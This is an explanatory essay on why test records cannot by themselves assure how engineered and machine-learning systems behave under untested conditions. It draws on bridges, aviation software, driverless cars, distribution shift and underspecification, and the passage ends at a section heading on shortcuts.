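# Why test results alone cannot assure a system's behaviour in conditions it was not tested in

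## Two kinds of evidence about how a system will behave

In engineering, assurance means giving people good reason to believe that a system will behave acceptably in use. Makers of aircraft, medical devices, weapons, driverless cars and AI models all do some form of it, and testing usually provides much of the evidence. Engineers run the system, count the outcomes, and treat the counts as grounds for trust. But in use, the system will meet conditions that the tests did not include. Statisticians and software engineers have long asked how far test results support trust in those conditions, and machine learning has made the question harder to answer.

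### A bridge and a heavier lorry

Suppose people trust one bridge because 1,000 lorries have crossed it, the heaviest weighing 20 tonnes, and it is still standing. They trust another because an engineer calculated its load limit from its drawings, its steel and the state of its beams. A driver wants to take a 30-tonne lorry across each.

A thousand safe crossings at 20 tonnes show that a bridge can hold 20 tonnes, and from ordinary knowledge of physical things we can infer that it can also hold 15. We can't infer that it would hold 30, because a bridge that would give way at 21 tonnes and one that would give way at 200 would produce the same test results. Another thousand crossings at 20 tonnes would not help us tell the two bridges apart.

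The engineer with the calculation has an answer. American practice uses a rating factor, which the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, sets out in its *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019). Without its safety margins, the formula is:

rating factor = (capacity − effect of the bridge's own weight) ÷ effect of the vehicle

A vehicle should stay off a bridge if its rating factor is below 1. In an invented example, the bridge has a capacity of 100, its own weight uses up 60, and a 20-tonne lorry adds 20. The lorry's rating factor is the remaining 40 divided by 20, or 2. The factor falls to about 1.3 for a 30-tonne lorry and 0.8 for a 50-tonne lorry. The real formula also multiplies each load by a safety factor, allows for the jolting of a moving vehicle, and reduces the capacity for visible deterioration. Engineers can calculate the factor for a 30-tonne lorry even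 if none has ever crossed, because the calculation uses a description of what holds the bridge up.

In practice engineers combine the two. In a proof load test they put the full load specified by the design code on the bridge, so they don't have to extrapolate to larger loads. In a diagnostic test they apply only a small fraction of that load, compare the measured response with the calculated one, and correct the model. The Transportation Research Board warns that in both cases they still have to work out what was carrying the weight on the day of the test. A seized bearing can stiffen a bridge and frozen soil can brace it, so a bridge that carried 30 tonnes in January may not carry them in June.

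Calculations can also fail to predict how a system will behave. The I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis had been in service for 40 years when its main span fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007. Thirteen people died and 145 were injured, according to *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The designers had made some of the gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the beams, far too weak. State engineers had calculated load ratings for the bridge in 1979 and again in the late 1990s, but the guidance they followed left out gusset plates, as the NTSB explains in its full accident report. The engineers believed the weakest point was elsewhere in the bridge.

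On the day of the collapse, a repaving crew had placed 287 tons of equipment and materials on the span. Together with the rush-hour traffic, this was the largest load the bridge had ever held, according to Construction Equipment's *I-35W Bridge Hearings Reveal Design Flaws* (2010). The crew's load added only about 3 per cent to the bridge's weight, but because it stood in one place it accounted for about 11 per cent of the force in the beam where the failure began. A properly designed bridge should still have held far more. The bridge had never carried that load in that place in its forty years of use, and the calculations had left out the plates.

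### Claims, evidence and changed conditions

An *assurance claim* states that a system will keep some kind of failure below a given rate in given conditions. For example, a claim about a bridge might be that, in any season, fewer than one in a million crossings by single lorries of up to 30 tonnes will cause collapse or lasting damage. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for the same three parts: the property the system should have, the level of dependability (preferably as a number), and the assumptions about the environment on which the claim depends.

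When people claim that a system is dependable, the conditions are the easiest part to leave out. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, repeats an established definition of an assurance case as a documented argument that a system is dependable "for a given application in a given environment". The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software met that standard on Ariane 4, where it had a good record. Engineers then reused it on Ariane 5, which picked up considerably more horizontal speed early in its flight. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's notice of the inquiry, reports that the new launcher flew normally for 36 seconds before both of its inertial reference systems failed at once, and it veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

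Two kinds of evidence can support an assurance claim. *Effects evidence* is what people observed when the system ran, such as passes, failures, crashes, interventions and scores. *Design-property evidence* comes from how the system is built or works inside, and includes code analysis, proofs, known mechanisms and enforced limits. "Effects-based assurance" here means assurance that rests wholly or mainly on effects evidence. It is not a standard term, and it is unrelated to "effects-based operations", a military phrase for planning action around its intended effects on an opponent.

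A system's test conditions are the mix of situations it meets in testing, including how often each occurs, and its deployment conditions are the mix it meets in use. A *distribution shift* is any difference between testing and use, either in this mix or in the right response to a situation. An *unseen condition* is a narrower case, in which a kind of situation occurs in use but never occurred in the tests.

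Hospitals provide examples of both. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a model trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Applied to 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance implied. A gradual change in patients, treatment or record-keeping could explain this. The gap between expected and actual performance can be larger. The 2026 review *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* reports that outside researchers tested a widely used commercial sepsis model at a large US hospital and found it substantially worse than its developer had claimed.

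The Covid pandemic created conditions that were absent from the training data of every earlier hospital model. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, which used more than 109,000 cases from a German university hospital, reports that nobody could foresee at the outset how far the data would change. Developers could adjust their models only afterwards.

### Why people rely on test records

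Anyone who can run a system can collect effects evidence, even without access to its inner workings. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fictional company that makes robots to work beside people and wants an AI agent to write its product code. The company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the paper, developers of the most advanced models do not currently make safety cases available. The company can still set the agent a few hundred tasks and count the mistakes.

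Running the whole system also reveals interactions that nobody predicted. The National Research Council describes emergency care units in which a dozen devices may be attached to one patient. Their makers designed each device in isolation, but the devices affect one another through the patient's body, where heart rate, breathing and blood chemistry are linked. A nurse on the ward might notice these effects, which an engineer analysing one device alone would miss.

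Testing reveals such an interaction only if it happens while someone is watching. The Council also describes a car whose air bags went off if the radio was on and the driver pressed the brake while a rear window was moving. Simulation tools that examined the electronic design found the fault, so the maker did not have to recall any cars. Test drivers would have found it only if they had happened to produce that combination.

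The best argument for effects evidence may be that it measures what people care about. Design checks don't measure harm directly, and software can pass every check against a requirement that should have been different. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in the assurance of critical software, point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that accidents of modern aircraft have come from faults in the safety requirements, never from a failure to verify the system against them. The paper gives the fatal Boeing 737 crashes as an egregious example, because the aircraft's makers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A count of crashes includes those caused by faulty requirements.

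### Systems that learn from examples

Engineers can check the behaviour of most conventional critical software against written requirements. They write down what the system must do (an autopilot, for example, must hold its altitude within some range), look for circumstances that could lead to harm, specify how the system should work, and verify the code against all of this. When a test passes, they can trace why and work out which other inputs the program will treat the same way.

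Machine learning removes much of this. Developers give a neural network a large set of examples and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on them, without anyone writing down what, for example, a pedestrian looks like. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the hope that a system that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones. That hope depends on what counts as "similar", which has no written definition. Testing every case is not possible either, because in any feasible time tests can cover only a fraction of the examples that the world can produce.

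A few measurements of a bridge can support wide conclusions because physical behaviour is mostly continuous, so a slightly heavier lorry bends a sound beam only slightly more. The National Research Council gives this as a reason why limited testing works for physical objects but rarely for software. Safety standards call trust based on a long record of operation "proven in use". But the textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* cautions that software has many decision points where its behaviour changes abruptly, so engineers cannot assume that a small change in use will cause only a small change in behaviour. Neural networks have a similar problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network misreads them.

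General-purpose models add a difficulty unrelated to their inner workings. The developer of a language model does not know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or to write code for a robot. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that whoever builds the application must therefore describe the environment and find its hazards. When the developer tests the model, the conditions, which are the third part of the assurance claim, have not yet been specified.

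A test record needs something added to it before it can support a claim about conditions outside the tests. Bloomfield approaches this problem with an idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A fabric swatch can stand for the cloth because it has the cloth's colour and texture. A test result can stand for future behaviour in the same way, provided that it shares the features for which engineers take it as evidence. The 20-tonne crossings do not share the feature that matters for a 30-tonne lorry, but an engineer who has a confirmed account of how the beams carry weight can still use them. For a neural network, someone has to find an equivalent of that account or a way to do without one.

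### Trusting the learned part, or working around it

Engineers disagree about which of these to attempt. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish two perspectives. The *dependability* perspective comes from aircraft and other traditional critical systems. It requires the people who build and assess a system to have a near-complete understanding of how it works, what its hazards are, and how the design removes or limits them. Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network, so on this view engineers should place little trust in the learned part and draw their confidence from what surrounds it, such as a simple conventional component that checks the network's output as it runs.

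Supporters of the *trustworthiness* perspective are more hopeful about the network. They hold that engineers can sometimes adequately assure the network itself through the way they develop, analyse, test, augment or restrict it.

Dependability corresponds only loosely to design evidence, and trustworthiness only loosely to testing. For example, a proof about a network's behaviour is design-property evidence about the network itself. Such proofs exist for small networks, but they do not scale to the size and complexity of the networks that matter most, which also lack a formal specification to prove anything against. For large models, the trustworthiness perspective therefore relies heavily on effects evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby looked at corporate and national AI safety frameworks in late 2024 and found only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke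 bad behaviour and developers then adjust the model to correct it. They made an exception for "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research proposal to check a system against a formal specification and an explicit model of the world.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, see merit in both perspectives and describe a spectrum between them. They clearly favour "safe use of AI" over "safe AI", and write that attempts at the latter typically provide little credible assurance. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, are nearer the middle. They look for extensions to conventional safety methods that, in combination, may narrow the gap between AI-based systems and conventional ones.

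The dependability perspective is most convincing where AI does one job inside an otherwise conventional system, such as perception in a driverless car. It is less useful when AI does nearly everything, as in an agent that books travel or writes software, because there is little conventional engineering around the AI and correct behaviour is hard to specify. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the checking in such systems will probably need more AI. The checker would then also be a learned component, and much of the evidence for trusting it would be its own test record.

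## What a clean test record proves, and what a change of conditions does to it

A system can pass every test and still have a fault that turns up once in ten thousand uses. If use resembles testing, a short calculation based on the number of tests passed gives an upper limit on how often such faults can turn up.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect the others. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An unreliable system can therefore pass a short run of trials by luck. If it fails one time in a hundred, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 10 trials in a row, but only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300.

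To turn this into a limit, we look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have been a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So:

p ≈ 3/n

After n clean trials, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean trials support a limit of 0.3 per cent. To claim less than one failure in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to act), the tester needs about 3 million clean trials. Those would take about five weeks if each trial took a second of computer time, and nearly six years if each took a minute of driving.

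A single failure in n tests raises the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The 95 per cent describes the method rather than any particular system. If twenty firms each test a system whose true failure rate is 3/n, about one will see no failures by chance, and that firm has the most reason to publish its results.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research institute RAND. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

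That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If people do die, the testers have to estimate the death rate, and they need to observe about 96 deaths to get within 20 per cent of the true figure. At the human rate this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Testing for more common harms takes far fewer miles. Drivers in the United States are involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock point out that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

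### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation authorities require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why the limit is so strict. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just meets the requirement still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

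The zero-failure bound would require 3 billion clean hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked a slightly different question: if a program has run for t hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, how long will it keep going? They calculated that the chance of surviving another s hours is

t ÷ (t + s)

A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has even odds of running without failure for another 1,000. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, someone would first have to watch it run that long, about 114,000 years. An observer with strong earlier reasons to trust the program could watch it for less time, but those reasons would need evidence of their own.

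Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a military-style command and control system whose reliability improved as failures led to repairs. By the 40th failure, the testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time between failures. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times that average, so each improvement required proportionally more testing. This happens because faults that show up often are found and removed early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

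In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy on a test bench would take more than a million years to produce a failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would still take 114 years. The systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

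Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from the debugging record instead of waiting. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

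Engineers might also have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and do so independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail will probably trouble another's. Testing can expose this dependence in unreliable programs, but very reliable ones would fail together so rarely that testers might wait a thousand years to see it happen.

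Testing can still establish low failure rates in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. They set such cases aside because a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second. Nuclear engineers have instead required less of the software. British guidance in the early 1990s allowed them to assume a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety software, a level that about 30,000 clean tests can support.

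In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. They deny that their 1993 work set a fixed numerical limit, although later writers often credited it with one. They add that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. Confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulator is accurate and whether the test oracle, the program that marks each result as a pass or a failure, marks correctly.

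### What the calculation takes for granted

The value of 3/n depends only on the number of trials. Everything else about the testing has to be assumed, and for most real test records at least one of those assumptions is doubtful.

Calculating a failure limit from the number of trials assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 slight variations on each of 3,000 scenes, and a system that handles one variation of a scene handles them all. The 3 million trials then amount to only 3,000 independent ones, so the record supports a limit of one failure in 1,000, not one in a million. Trials can also be linked over time. Bloomfield and Rushby mention software that slowly accumulates internal state as it runs. If testers restart it every morning, they will never see a failure that appears only after a month of continuous running.

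The system must also stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do. Strictly, every update sets n back to zero. A developer who releases an update each month never has more than a month of evidence about any one version, unless they can argue separately that the change was harmless. This is easier to argue for a program with well-separated parts than for a neural network, because retraining a network can alter every weight in it.

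The bound weakens when the oracle misses failures. If it detects only half of them, a clean record of n trials limits the rate of failures it can detect to 3/n, and so the true failure rate to 6/n.

A test record also holds only if the conditions stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment places on software. Machine-learning developers commonly assume that training data, test data and the data met in use are all drawn from a single unchanging source. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "closed-world assumption" and describe autonomous machines as moving out of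 the closed world into an open one.

### How often something new will turn up

Test records contain some information about situations that did not occur in them. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked out how to extract it at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate, which statisticians now call Good-Turing, is:

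chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Say a test fleet logs 10,000 traffic situations and sorts them into kinds. Forty of the kinds, such as a horse on a motorway or a sofa in the fast lane, occur exactly once. The chance that the next situation is of a kind not in the log is about 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4 per cent. A fleet that meets 1,000 situations a day should meet about four of these unlogged kinds on its first day.

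Counts of what did occur can be used to estimate the probability of what did not. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives the estimate by removing each observation from the log in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. If it doesn't, the observation would have surprised someone who had only the rest of the log. This happens exactly when a kind occurred only once. The log has 40 such kinds, so 40 of the 10,000 removals produce a surprise.

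AI developers have begun to use the idea. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider a developer who tests an AI agent, perhaps one that writes code, before releasing it. The developer can repair or plan for a failure that has already appeared, such as the agent deleting a database, but the greater worry is a kind of failure that has not appeared yet. Developers will naturally check the estimated chance of such a failure as they test and stop when it looks low, which makes them likely to stop when the estimate is low by luck. Li and colleagues therefore constructed an upper limit on this chance that remains valid whenever the developer stops. On records of real coding sessions, the limit was tighter than a Good-Turing limit with a simple correction for repeated checking.

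The answer depends heavily on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used motion-sensor recordings of people walking, sitting and so on. Sorted by activity alone, the recordings fell into 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of the movement made 78. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the estimated probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. The paper reports the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code and treats the agreement as a sign that the problem is general, but the hospital figure may only show that 275 admissions spread thinly over a long list of codes. A tester can always lower the figure by merging kinds, but merging is justified only if the system behaves alike across everything in the merged kind, which the count cannot show.

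*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that, without some assumption about how the probabilities are spread, no method can reliably estimate the total probability of unseen cases to within a small proportional error, even with unlimited data.

The main limit on using Good-Turing for assurance, though, is that it assumes unchanged conditions, as the zero-failure bound does. If the fleet gathered its 10,000 observations in winter, the 0.4 per cent is the chance of meeting a new kind of situation in winter. Where wildfires burn only in summer, the winter log cannot include their smoke, so smoke adds nothing to the count of kinds seen once. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test tasks differ from the tasks in use, but the developer has to know how they differ.

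### The same camera in different weather

A single failure rate hides the conditions that produced it. The overall rate is a weighted sum:

overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (how often the condition occurs × how often the system fails in it)

A hypothetical camera system has to recognise stop signs. Its makers run 100,000 tests, 95 per cent of them in clear weather and 5 per cent in glare from a low sun. The system misses 0.1 per cent of signs in clear weather and 4 per cent in glare. The makers then sell it in two places, one with much more glare and one that has some smoke as well.

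| Condition | Failure rate | Share of tests | Share of use: more glare | Share of use: glare and smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 95% | 60% | 58.8% |
| Glare | 4% | 5% | 40% | 39.2% |
| Smoke | unknown | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.295%** | **1.66%** | **between 1.63% and 3.63%** |

In the tests, clear weather contributes 0.95 × 0.1 per cent to the failure rate and glare contributes 0.05 × 4 per cent, for a total of 0.295 per cent. With 40 per cent glare, the total is 0.6 × 0.1 plus 0.4 × 4, or 1.66 per cent. The failure rate is more than five times as high, although the camera works as well in each kind of weather as it did before.

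The makers could have predicted this without new tests. Glare is eight times as common in use as in testing, so they would count each glare test eight times. Clear weather is rarer in use, so they would count each clear test 0.63 times. Of the 295 test failures, the 95 in clear weather would become 60 and the 200 in glare would become 1,600, giving 1,660 in 100,000, or 1.66 per cent. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, called importance reweighting, which weights each example by its probability in use divided by its probability in the original data.

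If no condition is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the overall failure rate in use cannot be more than k times the test rate, because each term in the sum grows by at most a factor of k. Here k is 8, so the rate in use would be at most 8 × 0.295 per cent, or 2.36 per cent, and we can calculate this limit without knowing which failures happened in glare. By the same rule, a clean record proves less when conditions change. Of 3 million clean tests in this mix, only 150,000 took place in glare, so the upper limit on the failure rate in glare alone is one in 50,000 rather than one in a million.

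The method breaks down for smoke, because its weight would be 2 per cent divided by zero. The makers can only calculate a range for the overall failure rate. Clear weather and glare now make up 98 per cent of use and contribute 0.98 × 1.66, which is 1.63 per cent. Smoke contributes nothing if the camera handles it perfectly and 2 per cent if it fails every time, so the overall rate is between 1.63 and 3.63 per cent. Another million tests in clear weather and glare would make the 1.63 more precise but wouldn't narrow the two-point range. If the buyer requires a rate below 2 per cent, these tests can't show whether the camera meets it.

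### Changes that reweighting cannot correct

Reweighting works when only the frequencies of conditions change, the tests include every condition that occurs in use, and someone knows the new frequencies. The standard vocabulary does not clearly separate this case from the smoke case. Researchers use the term covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. More glare and the arrival of smoke are both covariate shifts, but the makers can use their existing tests to correct only for the glare.

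The inputs can change even when the outside world does not. A camera mounting wears and starts to vibrate, a lens blurs, or one piece of software sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius. Hodge and colleagues also mention sampling bias, and note that some of the data a safety-critical system needs is too expensive or dangerous to collect. The gaps in the data are therefore not random, and a developer is more likely to lack examples of a child running into the road than of an empty car park.

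Another variety is label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes. For example, an outbreak might make a disease ten times as common, while sick patients look the same as sick patients did before, and healthy patients the same as healthy ones did. A hospital can then reweight its old results for the two groups, as with the clear and glare tests, if it knows the new share of sick patients.

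Reweighting does not help if the right answer changes. A driverless car should keep to the right in Calais and to the left in Dover, though an empty road may look much the same on camera in both places. A car could be correct on every French trial and wrong on nearly every English one. Because the frequency of each road scene has not changed, the French results would need no reweighting and would still predict perfect driving in England. Someone who watched only the camera images would not notice the problem either, because finding it requires knowing the English rule.

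An opponent can choose the conditions, so the failure rate that matters is the one in the worst condition, not the average over all conditions. If somebody can shine a bright lamp at the stop-sign camera whenever they like, that rate is 4 per cent rather than 0.295 per cent, and if they can make smoke, it could be 100 per cent. Even after 3 million clean tests, one input in a million might still cause a failure. That may be rare enough for ordinary users, but an opponent who finds such an input can use it every time.

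Developers can prepare for some of this by training a model for the worst mix of conditions in a range they choose, instead of for the average. Liu and colleagues describe several such methods, known as distributionally robust optimisation. The guarantee these methods provide does not cover a mix outside the chosen range.

### Two systems with identical records

A record of 20-tonne crossings does not show whether a bridge would collapse at 21 tonnes or at 200. The same problem applies to every system that has passed its tests. A second system could behave identically in every tested situation and differ in any way at all in the others. Both would have the same test record, so no calculation from that record could distinguish them, however large it is.

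With numbers, the construction takes one line. Suppose f(x) is the pressure that a heating controller sets when the outdoor temperature is x, and engineers test it at 10, 20 and 30 degrees. Now define a second controller:

g(x) = f(x) + c × (x − 10) × (x − 20) × (x − 30)

At each tested temperature one of the brackets is zero, so the two controllers agree exactly. They differ by 375 × c at 25 degrees, which is between tested points, and by 6,000 × c at 40 degrees, where c can be any number. Testing at more temperatures would add more brackets but still put no limit on c.

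Physics keeps c small for a steel beam. Littlewood and Strigini argue that testers can't rely on physics in this way for software, because software fails under particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some stress. Testers usually have no single stress they can raise beyond the working range. Something other than the test results therefore has to limit c, perhaps knowledge of how the system works or a mechanism that keeps its output within bounds.

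### A bound on error in use

Theorists have worked out what such a limit would have to contain for systems that learn. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a model that learns in one setting and works in another, such as a spam filter that learned from many people's email and now sorts a new user's. They proved an inequality that applies equally well to a test mix and a mix in use. Leaving aside an allowance for limited samples, it is:

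error in use ≤ test error + divergence + shared error

The *test error* is how often the model is wrong in the tests.

The *divergence* measures how far the test mix differs from the mix found in use, counting only differences that models of this type can detect. For any two models of the type, the rate at which they give different answers may change from one mix to the other. The divergence is the largest such change, in either direction, that any pair can produce.

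The *shared error* is the smallest sum of test error and error in use that any single model of the type could achieve. It is low only if one model could do well in both settings.

The proof limits how often the model and that best shared model can disagree. Suppose the test error is 2 per cent, the divergence is 10 per cent, and the best shared model is wrong 0.4 per cent of the time in the tests and 0.6 per cent in use. Whenever two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so these two disagree at most 2.4 per cent of the time in the tests. The divergence adds at most 10 percentage points, so they disagree at most 12.4 per cent of the time in use. When they agree, the model is wrong only if the best shared model is wrong too, which happens at most 0.6 per cent of the time. The model's error in use is therefore at most 13 per cent, the sum of the test error (2), the divergence (10)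 and the best shared model's two error rates (0.4 + 0.6).

The bound is safe but often very loose. For the stop-sign camera in the place with smoke, clear weather falls by 36.2 points, from 95 per cent of the mix to 58.8 per cent. If the models are flexible enough to tell the three kinds of weather apart, the divergence is at least as large as this drop. The bound then allows an error of about 36.5 per cent plus the shared error, while adding up the conditions one by one gave at most 3.63 per cent. The inequality does not use the makers' separate measurement of glare.

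The allowance for limited samples can be worse. It grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of model is. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million samples from each mix, the paper's formula adds 68 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Large neural networks are much more flexible than that, so for them the inequality is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for calculating a bound.

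The bound also separates what developers can measure from what they must assume. They measure the test error on labelled images, for which someone has recorded the right answers. They can estimate the divergence without labels from the field, by collecting raw images from the cameras in use and training a second model to tell them from the test images. Roughly speaking, if the second model does no better than guessing, the divergence is small. If it separates the two sets almost perfectly, the divergence is close to 100 per cent and the bound is useless.

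Measuring the shared error requires right answers from the field. Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small, which is reasonable for spam, because people mostly agree about what spam is, but not for the car that drives from Calais to Dover. If the roads look identical, the divergence is zero, and the French test error may be zero as well. But a model that sees only the road cannot keep to the right in France and to the left in England, so the shared error is 100 per cent. The developers could not discover this from raw images of Dover. They would need someone to tell them which side of the road the car should be on.

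## Why models with equal test scores behave differently on new data

The two heating controllers that agree at every tested temperature are hypothetical, but machine learning produces real pairs like them. A developer can train the same network twice on the same data, get two models with the same test score, and find that one performs much better than the other on damaged images. Researchers call the cause *underspecification*, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine which of many possible rules the model will use.

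### How training leaves the rule open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, introduce the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days. At the start, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of

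growth rate = β − 1/D

Suppose the early case counts show a growth rate of 0.2. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits, because 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, because 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both versions of the model predict the same case counts for the first few weeks, so both would pass a test on early counts held back from the fitting. But each early case of the first disease infects three people in total, compared with 1.4 for the second. At the peak, about 30 per cent of the population would have the first disease at once, compared with about 4.5 per cent for the second.

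A neural network has millions of weights instead of two unknowns. Training determines how the network behaves on the training mix, but many different settings of the weights do about equally well there. The weights start at random values, which partly determine the setting the developer gets.

The usual test doesn't narrow the choice between models that fit the training examples, because the developer draws the test examples from the same collection. Suppose one network recognises buses by their shape and another by their colour. If every bus in the collection is yellow, both networks will score well in training and testing. In a city with red buses, only the first will recognise them.

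### Fifty networks that differ only in their random start

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge image collection, and repeated its final training on ImageNet 30 times, each with a different seed.

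They then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. In this case, the inputs were the ordinary test photographs with heavy artificial damage. The table gives the average accuracy of each group, with the standard deviation across its members in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
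| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

If the ResNet-50 scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies should differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and about 11 points on pixelated ones. The score on ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with the score on any of these stress tests, so it was little help in choosing a copy.

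Copies of ResNet-50 with equal scores made different mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of these copies on 113 kinds of object that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in more varied settings and arrangements. The two copies in a pair disagreed on about a quarter of the ImageNet photographs and about half of the ObjectNet photographs.

The team found the same problem in a medical model. They trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more from one another on the new camera than on the standard test. Some of the extra spread could be expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. But the team calculated that the smaller sample alone would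 produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

In a genetics study, researchers built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from mostly British data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so they could swap one variant for another with little effect on the British test results. The predictors' performance varied far more among people in the same database whom the researchers classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the predictors' results in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both and 0 no relation. Knowing which predictor did best on British data was therefore almost no help in picking a good one for the other group.

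D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to other models trained by the same procedure, even if they all have the same ordinary test scores.

### Shortcuts

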